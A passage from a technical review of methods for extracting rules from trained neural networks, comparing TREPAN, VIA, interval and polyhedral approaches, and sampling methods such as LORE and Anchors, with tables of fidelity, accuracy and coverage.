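They compared these trees with trees that two other programs learned directly from the training data. C4.5, the successor to ID3, tests one feature at a time, while ID2-of-3 uses m-of-n tests. All figures are averages over examples that the programs had not seen:

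| Problem | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 95.9% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 87.8% | 89.2% |
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 74.6% | 71.0% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 90.9% | 90.3% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |

TREPAN's trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than the trees learned from the data. Their lead over both other programs was statistically significant except on the promoter problem. A tree learner therefore did better with the network's labels than with the original examples alone, at least on problems where the network was the better classifier. Craven says in his thesis that he chose such problems because there is little reason to extract a tree from a network that an ordinary tree can match.

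The promoter results show why fidelity and accuracy need separate measurements. The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of the examples. Because there were only two classes, one of them had to be right each time. Their accuracies imply that the disagreements the network got right made up about 8.7% of all examples, and those the tree got right about 5.7%. The network was wrong on 9.4% of all examples, so the tree gave the correct answer for more than half of the network's mistakes. This is welcome in a classifier, but somebody studying the tree to find out where the network goes wrong would miss most of the network's mistakes.

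The trees were also small. Here "symbols" counts every condition in every test:

| Problem | TREPAN: tests | TREPAN: symbols | ID2-of-3: tests | ID2-of-3: symbols | C4.5: tests | C4.5: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 11.2 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 77.3 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Heart disease | 11.8 | 20.8 | 15.7 | 48.8 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Protein coding | 10.0 | 36.0 | 66.0 | 455.3 | 155.0 | 155.0 |
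| Promoters | 9.2 | 23.8 | 12.6 | 47.5 | 11.2 | 11.2 |

The largest difference was on protein coding, where C4.5 needed about 15 times as many tests and was still slightly less accurate. On the promoter problem, C4.5's tree had fewer symbols. Craven and Shavlik concluded that their trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but they measured only the trees' size, not whether people understood them.

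### Larger networks and misleading samples

For his thesis, Craven added harder problems and let the trees grow to 31 tests. In one of the new problems, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, the classifier was a combination of twenty networks, with more than 10,000 weights and biases on average. TREPAN needed no changes for this, since all it uses from a classifier is the predicted class. VIA would have had to represent all twenty networks and how their outputs were combined.

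The telephone problem also showed that made-up inputs can make the trees less faithful to the network. Fidelity was 89.3% with these inputs and rose to over 95% when Craven used only the training examples. Many features of a telephone line depend on each other, but TREPAN's model ignored most of these relationships, so it often generated combinations that seldom or never occur.

Without the extra inputs, fidelity fell on three other problems: heart, promoter and stress (predicting which syllables to stress in English words). Drawing the extra inputs uniformly instead of from the model lowered fidelity on the heart, stress and telephone problems.

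TREPAN also extracted a decision tree from a network that Crites and Barto had trained to control lifts in a building. The network has 47 inputs and estimates the value of stopping a lift at the next floor and of carrying on. A tree with four tests chose the same action as the network about 90% of the time, and this rate hardly changed under traffic patterns that were absent from its training data. Most disagreements occurred where the network rated the two actions almost equally. A fidelity of 90% does not distinguish such close calls from serious errors.

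### Craven's verdict on VIA

Craven judged extraction methods by how many kinds of network they could handle (generality) and how well they worked with large networks and many inputs (scalability). He called VIA perhaps the most general of the methods he reviewed. It accepts real-valued and discrete inputs and requires only that the transfer functions be continuous and monotonic. But he thought it scaled poorly, because nobody had combined it with an efficient search and because it often extracted rules that were too specific.

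The complaint about the search applies more to the procedure around VIA than to VIA itself, and the 1994 method was a possible remedy. Craven and Shavlik said more narrowly that Thrun had shown how to verify an m-of-n rule but had not developed a search that could find concise sets of rules.

Over-specific rules are a more basic problem, because VIA can produce them when it fails to confirm wider ones. Craven gives no figures for how often this happened. Even with a perfect test, the robot-arm experiment would have produced some narrow rules because of the shape of the class boundary.

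Craven also criticized the field more widely. He argued that lists of conjunctive rules are often too long to understand, citing Thrun's results among the evidence, and that none of the methods he reviewed offered a controlled way to trade fidelity for simplicity. With TREPAN, a user who wants at most five tests can ask for a tree of that size and see how much fidelity it loses.

A user of VIA can also stop after ten rules. Those rules remain exact, but they describe fewer inputs than a longer list would, so stopping early reduces coverage rather than fidelity. This tradeoff suits somebody who needs certainty about part of the input space more than somebody who wants an overview of the whole.

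The published results don't show which method describes a network better, because Thrun measured coverage by volume over all joint angles and Craven measured agreement on examples from real data sets. A region with a large volume may contain few or no real cases.

### What random inputs can establish

The difference between the two approaches is clearest when both have to check the same rule. Suppose that somebody draws n inputs independently from some distribution over the region and the network agrees with the rule on all of them. If the rule failed on a share ε of that distribution, the chance of seeing no failure would be

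(1 − ε)^n

For ε = 1% and n = 299, this is 4.95%. So if 299 inputs all agree with the rule, one can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 1% of the distribution. (Craven's formula gives 268 for the same settings, because it relies on an approximation that is slightly too optimistic here.)

The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of inputs, the size of the network or its transfer functions, though each run takes longer on a larger network. For a network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 10 outputs, 299 runs take about 1.6 million multiplications, while a single sweep of VIA requires solving 420 linear programmes. The runs can also be done without knowing the weights.

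The price is that the failure rate never reaches zero:

| Failure rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Each further decimal place takes ten times as many inputs. A test on 30,000 random inputs will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million cases, however serious that failure is.

The result also holds only for the distribution that supplied the inputs. If TREPAN draws them from its own model, the 1% refers to that model, which can be far from the real data, as the telephone problem shows. Craven similarly notes that guarantees from learning theory require examples from the true distribution. He adds that these examples need no labels, because the network supplies the labels. A hospital could therefore use thousands of undiagnosed patient records.

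The 95% applies to a single region chosen before the draw. If somebody checks 1,000 rules that each fail on 1% of their region, about 50 will still pass. To keep the chance of even one such error below 5%, each rule needs 986 inputs instead of 299. The increase is modest, but a program that ignores the problem and reports only the rules that passed can easily make them look more reliable than they are.

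A random sample can miss the exceptions to a false rule. In the XOR network from the earlier examples, the output is above 0.5 when x1 + x2 lies between about 0.5 and 1.5. The rule "if x1 and x2 both lie in [0.23, 0.7], then y is above 0.5" is false, because at (0.23, 0.23) the sum is only 0.46. The exceptions form a triangle in one corner of the box, covering 0.36% of its area. A sample of 299 inputs drawn uniformly from the box has a 34% chance of missing the triangle entirely.

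The conclusion from such a sample would still be correct, since the rule does fail on less than 1% of the box. VIA would not accept the rule, and it would narrow the possible exceptions to the corner where both inputs lie between 0.230 and about 0.270. The rule fails on half of that square, so a few random inputs drawn from it would almost certainly include an exception.

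## Later attempts to extract rules with intervals and polyhedra, 1996–2003

TREPAN made extraction easier by not requiring proof that the rules were correct. Between 1996 and 2003, several other researchers tried to find better replacements for VIA's linear programming or its boxes while still proving their rules correct.

### Intervals without linear programming

In 1996 Filer and Austin published a method that searches recursively for boxes and tests each one by interval analysis. As Corbett-Clark describes it, this test matches Gallant's forward test, which can reject valid boxes that VIA would accept.

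They needed many rules even for small problems. Their first data set had two continuous inputs and 49 examples. They needed 947 rules, about 19 per example, to reach 88% accuracy, while the network reached 96%. The second had four inputs and 450 examples, and about 2,000 rules came close to the network's accuracy. Cutting these to about 60 lowered the accuracy by roughly 20%.

A slanted class boundary doesn't easily explain 947 rules. In the earlier triangle example, 511 well-placed boxes leave only 1/512 of the area uncovered. Unless the network's boundary was very irregular, many of the rules' boxes were probably smaller than they had to be, because of either the forward test or the way the search divided the space.

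Palade, Neagu and Puscasu, in *Rule extraction from neural networks by interval propagation* (2000), also passed intervals through ordinary trained networks. They added a procedure for inverting the network (working back from outputs to inputs) and tested it on a standard control problem. Palade and Neagu, in later work with Patton, objected that VIA leaves some rules undecided and that the intervals it finds are not always optimal.

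Both objections are correct, but plain interval propagation also keeps only one interval per unit between layers. Its bounds are never tighter than those from linear programming, so replacing linear programming with it can save time but can't by itself decide more rules.

### Growing a box by gradient descent

Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez, in *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic* (2003), changed the way a box grows. Instead of widening one interval at a time, as Thrun did, they moved all the bounds together:

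1. Choose an input and run the network to find its class.
2. Set a target interval for each output unit: [0.5, 1] for that class and [0, 0.5] for the others.
3. Starting from a box that contains only the chosen input, compute the output intervals by forward interval arithmetic.
4. Adjust the bounds of the box by gradient descent, the method that trains the network's weights, so that the output intervals approach their targets.
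5. Choose a new input that no rule covers, and repeat.

The error that gradient descent reduces is

E = ¼ Σ_k [(t_k^L − o_k^L)² + (t_k^U − o_k^U)²]

where t_k^L and t_k^U are the lower and upper ends of the target for output k, and o_k^L and o_k^U are the ends of the computed interval. A small error does not make a rule valid. For a target of [0.5, 1], the interval [0.48, 1] has an error of 0.0001 and [0.55, 1] has an error of about 0.0006. Gradient descent therefore prefers the first, although only the second proves the rule. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that the final box will "normally" be a valid rule, but also that a rule's output interval always lies inside the target. The second statement holds if the program checks the final interval and discards boxes that fail, which takes one forward pass.

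To find uncovered inputs, they scanned a grid of evenly spaced points. They tested the method on four small data sets, with ten networks for each. The coverage figures count only random inputs for which exactly one output unit was active:

| Data set | Inputs | Grid spacing | Average rules | Average coverage | Fewest rules for one network | Coverage of those rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance scale | 4 | 0.2 | 331 | 74.2% | 323 | 75.0% |
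| Balance scale | 4 | 0.13 | 746 | 83.1% | 671 | 82.0% |
| Liver disorders | 6 | 0.2 | 6,357 | 92.6% | 64 | 100% |
| Liver disorders | 6 | 0.13 | 19,290 | 85.1% | 1 | 89.3% |
| MONK's problem 1 | 6 | 0.2 | 8,900 | 81.1% | 5,036 | 82.4% |
| MONK's problem 1 | 6 | 0.13 | 47,211 | 81.3% | 35,842 | 82.6% |
| MONK's problem 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 7,288 | 93.2% | 64 | 100% |
| MONK's problem 2 | 6 | 0.13 | 12,943 | 83.2% | 1 | 87.6% |

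The abstract gives only the most favourable results, from the network with the fewest rules out of ten: one rule covers 86% of the network's output (the table has 87.6% and 89.3%), and 64 rules cover all of it. The average numbers of rules for the same data sets are in the thousands.

The single-rule networks were probably very simple. A box that covers 87.6% of a six-dimensional space spans about 98% of each input's range, so the network gives nearly every input the same class. On the second MONK's problem, this suggests that the network had not learned the task and output "no" almost everywhere. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report the accuracy of individual networks.

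The grid may also explain the drop from 100% to 87.6% when the spacing became finer. If the inputs run from 0 to 1 and the grid starts at 0, a spacing of 0.13 puts the last point at 0.91. A box that reaches 0.98 on every input then contains all the grid points, and the program stops after one rule. With a spacing of 0.2, the grid includes points at 1, which are outside the box, so the program continues.

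The first MONK's problem gives a better idea of how many rules are usually needed. Only 432 different robots exist and four rules define the class, but describing the networks took 47,211 rules on average with the finer grid. Most of these rules describe inputs between the values that a robot can have.

According to Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, the number of hidden units and weights has little effect on the amount of computation, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With eight values per input, six inputs give 262,144 points and ten give more than a billion. They therefore recommended choosing a few important inputs first.

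For the balance data, they also tried starting new rules from 5,000 random uncovered inputs. This raised coverage to 95.2% and the number of rules to 2,963.

### Why boxes cover so little

Corbett-Clark argued that a better test or search could not solve this problem, because boxes have the wrong shape. Suppose that a flat, slanted boundary cuts off a corner of the input space, and that the corner belongs to one class. With d inputs, suitably scaled, the corner contains all points with x_i ≥ 0 and x_1 + ... + x_d ≤ 1. Its volume is 1/d!. The largest box inside it has sides of length 1/d and a volume of 1/d^d, so it fills a share of

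d! / d^d

of the corner. This is the 50% from the earlier triangle when d = 2, and it falls quickly as d grows. Corbett-Clark compared boxes with ellipsoids and with "city-block" regions, which are diamonds in two dimensions:

| Inputs | Box | Ellipsoid | City-block region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 78% | 100% |
| 4 | 9.4% | 46% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.036% | 9.0% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.0000023% | 0.58% | 100% |

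The calculation assumes that the boundary slants across every input. Boxes do much better when the boundary depends on only a few inputs, as with Thrun's two-condition rule for the robot arm.

A city-block rule starts from a typical example p, called a prototype, and applies to every input x for which

Σ_i |x_i − p_i| / u_i ≤ 1

The number u_i sets how far input i may move from the prototype when all the others stay in place. It can differ between increases and decreases, and it can be infinite, in which case a move in that direction doesn't reduce how far the other inputs may move. City-block regions fit flat boundaries perfectly but curved ones less well. Against a spherical boundary with 20 inputs, the best city-block rule covers only 0.25% of the space. A city-block rule is also harder to read than a box, because the reader has to add up contributions instead of checking each input separately.

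### Exact agreement or more coverage

The other way to cover more inputs is to let rules cross the class boundary. In a two-dimensional example from Corbett-Clark, four boxes covered about 64% of the data when they had to agree with the network everywhere and about 85% when they didn't. Four city-block rules that agreed with the network everywhere covered about 94%.

He wanted to limit how bad such disagreements could be, so he defined a measure called comparative safety. For each input the rules cover, one divides the network's probability for the rule's class by its probability for the class it ranks highest. Comparative safety is the lowest such ratio. If the network gives heart disease a probability of 70% and a rule predicts no heart disease, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. A comparative safety of 1 means that every rule is valid.

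A single terrible answer can bring a rule set's comparative safety close to zero, even if its fidelity is 99%. Corbett-Clark therefore ruled out estimating comparative safety from random inputs, and his method has to prove a bound for the whole region.

The proof uses straight-line approximations. For a network with one hidden layer, the program cuts each sigmoid into segments and replaces each segment by a straight line with a known maximum error h_i. This divides the input space into cells, and within a cell the net input of the output unit is a linear function of the inputs, with an error of at most

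Σ_i |w_i| h_i

where w_i is the weight from hidden unit i to the output. The program finds where the class boundary can pass through the cells, builds flat-sided regions that lie safely on one side, and grows rules inside them.

Unlike VIA, this method keeps the relations between hidden units. In the earlier network with h1 + h2 = 1 and h3 + h4 = 1, the output has a constant net input of 0.1, and VIA needed at least eight slices to prove that this is positive. This method can instead cut each sigmoid at a net input of zero and approximate each side with one line, with an error of at most 0.0204. The slopes of h1 and h2 cancel, as do those of h3 and h4, and the total error is at most 0.082. The net input is therefore at least 0.018, and checking four cells is enough to prove the rule for the whole square.

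Adding hidden units and segments can make the number of cells very large. Corbett-Clark limited the accuracy of his approximations so that no network needed more than a few tens of thousands of cells.

### Two rules for heart disease

He tested the method on three medical data sets. The one on heart disease had 270 patients and 13 variables, which became 17 network inputs. For each shape, the program first grew 1,000 rules per class, all with a comparative safety of 1:

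| Shape of the rules | Coverage of new made-up inputs | Coverage of the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 14% | 27% |
| Ellipsoid | 32% | 51% |
| City-block | 95% | 99% |

The program then selected the most useful city-block rules. The best two covered 245 of the 270 patients, or 91%, and agreed with the network on all of them. They covered only 75% of the made-up inputs, which Corbett-Clark suspected were more spread out than real patients' data.

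Two proved rules covered 91% of the cases, far fewer rules than Thrun or Filer and Austin needed. However, the network had only one hidden unit, the number chosen by cross-validation. The class boundary of such a network is always flat, which is the ideal case for city-block rules. Each rule also uses all 13 variables and contains 30 numbers, counting zeros, while the network has only 20 weights and biases, so a list of the weights might have been a simpler explanation.

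Lowering the comparative safety to 0.43 barely increased the coverage of the initial rules, and boxes and ellipsoids still did badly. This is expected with a flat boundary, because allowing some disagreement moves the boundary but doesn't change the shape of the corner. In this experiment, the shape of the rules mattered much more than the tradeoff between agreement and coverage, which Corbett-Clark had argued was inherent.

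### Carrying polyhedra backward

When boxes fit a boundary badly, the boundary can instead determine the shape of the regions. Maire (1999), in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, extracted rules by inverting the network, computing all the inputs that lead to the outputs representing a class. VIA's backward phase is similar but reduces the result to one interval per unit. Maire propagated unions of polyhedra (regions with flat sides) backward, which preserves relations between units from one layer to the next.

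The step back through a layer's weights is exact. If the allowed net inputs z satisfy Cz ≤ d, and z = Wx + b, then the activations x of the previous layer must satisfy

CWx ≤ d − Cb

The sigmoid is the difficult part because it turns a polyhedron's flat sides into curved ones. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) describes how Maire's method approximates the sigmoid with straight pieces and handles each combination of pieces separately.

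The earlier XOR network makes a convenient example. Its two hidden units have net inputs of 10s − 5 and 10s − 15, where s = x1 + x2, and the output is true when h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5. Suppose one replaces the sigmoid by 0 below a net input of −2, by 1 above 2, and by 0.5 + z/4 in between. Two units with three pieces each have nine combinations, and three of them contain inputs of the class "true":

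| h1 | h2 | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| on the slope | 0 | s from 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | s from 0.7 to 1.3 |
| 1 | on the slope | s from 1.3 to 1.5 |

Together, the three regions form the diagonal band from 0.5 to 1.5, which fills 75% of the square.

The answer is slightly off, because the true boundary lies about 0.00002 inside each edge of this band. A rule for the whole band would therefore have exceptions in two very thin strips. Maire says in the abstract that fidelity can be made arbitrarily high, which is weaker than soundness. A proof would also need a bound on the approximation error, like the one Corbett-Clark used.

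The number of polyhedra can grow exponentially with the number of units. Forets and Schilling give a bound of order b^(kn) for k layers of n units and a transfer function with b pieces. With three pieces and one layer of 50 hidden units, there are about 7 × 10^23 combinations, although many may be empty. Breutel and Maire later added another approximation, based on nonlinear optimization, so the method could handle larger networks.

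Melnik and Pollack (1999) avoided the approximation by working with threshold networks, whose units are either on or off. The class regions of these networks have flat sides, and their Decision Intersection Boundary Algorithm finds them, even with several hidden layers. ReLU networks also consist of linear pieces, and Forets and Schilling invert them exactly.

### Using an ordering of the inputs

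When inputs are true or false, a sound test can sometimes avoid intervals. D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, used an ordering of the input combinations. Suppose each input has a fixed direction of change, either false to true or true to false, that never lowers the output, whatever the other inputs are. If the network outputs "true" for one combination, it must then also output "true" for every combination reached by changing inputs only in those directions.

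One run of the network is therefore enough to test a rule. The program sets the inputs in the rule to their required values and all the others to their least favourable values. This corrects the mistake in Saito and Nakano's test, which accepted a false rule in the earlier example because it never tried the least favourable value of the omitted input x4.

This works with hidden layers as long as every path from an input to the output changes the output in the same direction. The XOR network doesn't meet this condition, because raising x1 raises the output through h1 and lowers it through h2. Each hidden unit still has an ordering on its own, so a program can analyse the units separately and combine the results. The combined result can still be sound, but it may miss valid rules for the same reason that interval tests do.

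An ordering speeds up testing more than it shortens the list of rules. If a network with 20 inputs outputs "true" whenever at least ten are true, it has 184,756 maximally general conjunctive rules, all of which a single m-of-n rule replaces. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues report very high fidelity on standard examples and real-world problems.

Krishnan's COMBO, which Corbett-Clark reviews, also uses order, but among the weights of a single unit. It sorts them by size and searches the combinations in a tree. This makes the search more efficient, though still exponential. For a data set on iris flowers, COMBO found four rules that had the same error as the network.

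### What proved rules cost

Corbett-Clark noticed that methods that guaranteed their rules needed far more rules than methods that didn't. One of his examples of a method without guarantees is Setiono's from 1997, which described a network for sonar signals, with 60 continuous inputs, in eight rules that were about as accurate as the network. Setiono first pruned the network from 186 weights to 15 and sorted the input values into bins. He judged the match between the rules and the network by performance on the training data, so the rules could still have exceptions on other inputs.

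The interval methods had no comparable success with many inputs. Filer and Austin used at most four inputs and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues at most six, and both often needed hundreds or thousands of rules. Corbett-Clark's two rules handled 17 inputs, but only for a network with a flat class boundary. The main obstacle for polyhedral methods is the number of hidden units, not inputs, and a region with dozens of linear conditions is hardly easier to read than the network. None of these experiments produced a short list of proved rules that covered most of the input space of a network with many inputs and a curved class boundary.

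## Why sampling was used more, from the late 1990s

Around 2000, methods that proved their rules correct still worked only on small or unusually simple networks. Researchers who accepted approximate rules faced fewer obstacles and kept publishing methods that learn rules from a network's outputs.

### How large the difference was

El Mekkaoui and colleagues sorted their 89 papers into 81 methods and classed only three of the papers under VIA. Counting the rows in their tables gives 24 methods that treat the network as a black box, including TREPAN, ANN-DT, STARE, LORE and Anchors, and 35 decompositional methods, which read the network's weights. Sampling therefore overtook VIA but did not replace decompositional methods.

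*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) is a wider survey, covering 132 extraction methods for neural networks and other trained models. Nearly half of them need only the model's outputs. The methods were found through the first two pages of results for each search query and the bibliographies of earlier surveys, so the survey's proportions partly reflect what search engines rank highly.

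These counts cover publications, so they don't show how much each method was used in practice. A bank that runs TREPAN every week adds nothing to them, and a method nobody used after its first paper counts as much as a popular one.

Later papers give some idea of which methods people adopted. Karim and Zhou (2015), in *X-TREPAN*, extended TREPAN to networks that predict numbers. They also mention that Baesens and colleagues had applied TREPAN to credit risk, where its accuracy compared well with logistic regression and C4.5. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Anchors is widely used as a baseline for other explanation methods. *Bern2Edge* (2026) cites TREPAN as its example of the black-box approach and lists VIA among "earlier" techniques.

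*Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) even describes rule extraction in general as approximating a network using its inputs and outputs, although it also lists decompositional methods. The newest systematic review, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons*, covers January 2017 to June 2025, which is too late to show how VIA came to be used less.

### Four later samplers

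**ANN-DT**, which Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws published in 1999, creates extra inputs by interpolating between training examples. The network labels these inputs, and ANN-DT grows a binary decision tree from the results. It can also describe networks that output a number instead of a class. In *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* (2008), Dancey compared his own method with ANN-DT on problems with numeric outputs.

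Dancey's thesis also shows why samplers create extra inputs. On an artificial problem with a sine-shaped class boundary, the fidelity and accuracy of his trees rose as he added more of these inputs. Across 16 real data sets, his trees predicted more accurately than trees learned directly from the data.

**STARE**, published by Zhou, Chen and Chen in 2000, uses statistics on inputs labelled by the network to produce "priority rules". The reader goes down the list and applies the first rule that fits. A later rule may be false on its own, because it only has to be right for inputs that no earlier rule fits. The same researchers later developed REFNE, which extracts rules from groups of networks. *CORTEX* (2025) reviews REFNE and other black-box methods alongside TREPAN.

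**LORE**, which Guidotti and colleagues introduced in 2018, explains one prediction at a time:

1. Start from the input to be explained and generate similar inputs with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most suitable candidates.
2. Ask the network for the class of each.
3. Train a decision tree on these answers.
4. Report the path that the original input takes through the tree as a rule, together with changes to the input that would lead to another class.

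The rule describes the small tree. Whether it also describes the network depends on how well the tree fits near that input.

**Anchors**, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), also explains single predictions but comes with a statistical guarantee. *MAnchors* (2025), a proposal for speeding it up, gives the exact definition. Let f be the classifier, x the input to be explained, and D a distribution of altered versions of x. The precision of a rule r that covers x is

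precision(r) = P(f(z) = f(x)), for z drawn from D among the inputs that satisfy r

and the method looks for the rule with the largest coverage that meets the condition

P(precision(r) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

The threshold τ limits how often the rule may be wrong. With τ = 0.95, it may fail on up to one altered input in twenty. δ limits the risk that a lucky sample makthe rule seem precise enough when its true precision is below τ. The two are easy to confuse, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* writes the condition with a single tolerance, also called δ, for the share of exceptions.

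Anchors starts with an empty rule, which covers everything, and adds conditions on the features of x. At each step it uses most of its queries on the candidate rules that are hardest to tell apart. Like Thrun's splitting procedure, it searches from general to specific, but it follows only the branch that contains x.

### Reasons that the literature supports

The best-documented reason is that samplers work on almost any classifier. Ciatto and colleagues note that black-box methods can in principle describe any supervised predictor, while each decompositional method works only on a particular kind. They also list a 2005 adaptation of TREPAN to support vector machines, which have no layers of units. Dancey designed his algorithms for existing networks and for other black-box classifiers.

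El Mekkaoui and colleagues use four criteria from Thrun to assess rule extraction methods for deep networks. A method should work with any architecture and any training procedure, its rules should be correct, and its rule language should be expressive and compact. They conclude that methods that fit a simple model to the network's outputs are the most appropriate.

But such methods don't meet the third criterion, and the review acknowledges that they are approximations that may not describe the network accurately. VIA meets this criterion better than any sampling method. The recommendation therefore gives applicability more weight than correctness. That is reasonable for someone with a large network and no applicable method of proof, but it doesn't follow Thrun's list of criteria.

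The other stated reason is the amount of computation required. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) describes black-box methods as efficient and weight-reading methods as faithful, but adds that weight-reading methods typically scale only to very small networks because the search space grows exponentially with the number of attributes. This criticism is aimed at methods that work layer by layer, but VIA had a similar problem with the number of boxes.

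The test also requires much less computation with sampling. For the earlier network with 100 inputs, an ordinary computer can produce the 10,000 answers that TREPAN's later version needs for each node in well under a second, while a full sweep of VIA may not determine whether even one rule holds.

Zilke's *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks* compared the two approaches on deep networks but did not test VIA. His method, DeepRED, fits decision trees to each layer and merges them. The baseline was C4.5 trained on the network's final outputs. DeepRED did better on several tasks, so using the network's inner layers had advantages, but some of its runs never finished because they needed too much memory or time.

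Sampling is not always fast either. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a program that fits one decision tree to a model's answers and then uses a constraint solver to derive rules from the tree. Over 100 test inputs, it was roughly 10 to 100 times faster than Anchors, which runs a new search for each input. Its rules were also more precise and more general on average, but longer. Anchors returned a rule for every input, while ReasonX returned none when its tree was not confident enough.

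Requiring more confidence made Anchors' rules less general. A user can therefore choose between a narrow rule with few exceptions and a broad one with more exceptions. Craven found that VIA and the other early methods lacked a similar control.

### Reasons that are plausible but hard to document

Samplers have the advantage of concentrating on inputs that resemble real cases, while Thrun measured coverage by volume. This advantage comes partly from how people used VIA. A program can also start VIA's boxes at real examples and count how many other examples they cover, as Corbett-Clark did with his proved rules.

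The ability to handle mixed data probably wasn't a major reason for using sampling more. A decision tree can test whether a jacket is red and whether a temperature is above 38 degrees without special preparation. VIA also accepts both kinds of feature, though it may need extra linear conditions on the inputs. Most of the methods in Ciatto and colleagues' survey handle discrete features, continuous features or both, so this ability didn't set sampling apart.

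TREPAN may have been used more partly because Craven and Shavlik put their program online, so others could run or extend it without rebuilding it from a paper. This was unusual, as Ciatto and colleagues found working software for only 27 of the 132 methods they reviewed, and only ten of these came as reusable libraries. A simple sampler is also easy to build, because the user only has to relabel the data with the network's outputs and pass it to a standard tree program, whereas VIA needs a linear programming solver and access to every weight. How much this influenced people's choices is a guess, since nobody seems to have compared the later use of methods with and without code.

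Expectations of extracted descriptions also changed. Ciatto and colleagues define extraction as producing symbolic knowledge that reflects a predictor's behaviour with high fidelity, and add that this knowledge should in principle be able to make predictions itself. A decision tree predicts a class for every input, but a list of proved boxes like Thrun's, which covers 84% of the space, gives no answer for the rest unless somebody adds a default class, which is unproved.

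Timing may also have limited VIA's use. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found many papers from the 1990s and then a decline, which they tentatively attribute to falling interest in neural networks. Thrun's method still needed a better search and tighter bounds when fewer people were working on such problems. By the time interest returned, networks were far larger, and methods that ignored the weights could be applied to them immediately.

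None of this shows that samplers gave better descriptions. El Mekkaoui and colleagues compare the methods' properties, not their results, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that scored VIA and a sampler in the same way on the same network.

### Anchors that contradict each other

Any rule with a precision below 100% can be wrong for some inputs, and two such rules can give the same input different classes. Ribeiro and colleagues had left open how to find these conflicts. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025), Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva repeated the original Anchors experiments and searched for such conflicts.

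The classifiers in the experiments predict whether released prisoners will reoffend, whether a loan will turn out badly, and whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. Siala and colleagues generated an anchor for every input in the validation set, for each data set and each of four kinds of classifier. A logic solver then determined whether any input could satisfy the conditions of both anchors in each pair with different classes. The solver also applied some basic constraints, such as that a length of 17 can't be greater than 30.

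They found conflicts in all twelve cases. The percentages give the share of conflicting pairs among all pairs of anchors with different classes:

| Data set | Anchors for the neural network | Conflicting pairs | Neural network | Random forest | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 341 | 150 | 0.52% | 0.25% | 0.31% | 7.81% |
| Loans | 159 | 66 | 1.07% | 1.18% | 2.47% | 9.38% |
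| Income | 597 | 3,212 | 3.61% | 3.27% | 4.03% | 7.86% |

A classifier gives each input only one class, so when two anchors conflict, at least one of them is false for some input. For the neural network on the income data, an anchor conflicts with nearly 11 others on average. VIA's rules can't conflict in this way because they are provably correct.

The conflicts don't violate the Anchors guarantee, because it allows exceptions. The figures also don't measure how many real people fall into the overlaps, because the solver needs only one possible input, however unlikely, to find an overlap. A few very broad false anchors could account for many of the conflicting pairs.

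Siala and colleagues suggest that anchors are better when the classifier predicts better. The loan data don't fit this well, because logistic regression had the second-highest test accuracy, 83.5%, but the highest percentage of conflicting pairs. The shape of its boundary may partly explain this. The boundary is flat and usually slanted, so a box has to be small or cross it. Forests and boosted trees are built from tests on single features, so their boundaries run along the sides of boxes.

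Every input follows exactly one path through a single decision tree, such as TREPAN's, so the tree never gives conflicting predictions. This makes its errors harder to notice. If two anchors give conflicting predictions for the same input, at least one must be wrong, which is clear without querying the classifier again. A tree's predictions can differ from the network's without any such conflict.

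### One rule, two distributions

Precision and fidelity are averages over a distribution of inputs, so the same rule can pass or fail depending on which distribution the user picks. In the XOR network from the earlier examples, the output is above 0.5 when x1 + x2 lies between about 0.5 and 1.5. The rule "if x1 and x2 both lie in [0.1, 0.7], then y is above 0.5" therefore fails in one corner of the box, a triangle where x1 + x2 is below 0.5.

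- If the inputs are spread evenly over the box, 12.5% of them fall into the triangle, and the precision is 87.5%.
- If each input follows a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 0.02% of those in the box fall into the triangle, and the precision is about 99.98%.

With a threshold of 95%, Anchors should reject the rule in the first case and accept it in the second. Both figures are correct, but somebody who wants to get around the rule can choose x1 = x2 = 0.2, where y is about 0.09, instead of drawing inputs from either distribution. Under Wurm's stricter definition, a rule must hold for every input, so this one fails whatever the distribution, and VIA would not accept it.

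Recent experiments have measured similar effects in explanations of single predictions. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) examines simple models fitted to a classifier's outputs around one input. It scores them by how much they improve on a reference predictor, because agreement alone can be misleading: if 95% of the surrounding inputs belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class agrees with the classifier 95% of the time. In one experiment, the score was much lower close to the explained input than across the whole neighbourhood. The paper therefore recommends reporting the average but also checking the explained input and any region that matters for the intended use.

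*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found a related problem with LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model around one input. LIME matched the classifier better than the paper's own method on new samples from the neighbourhood, but less well when the comparison used only the inputs picked out by the features in the explanation, which are the inputs a reader would naturally apply it to.

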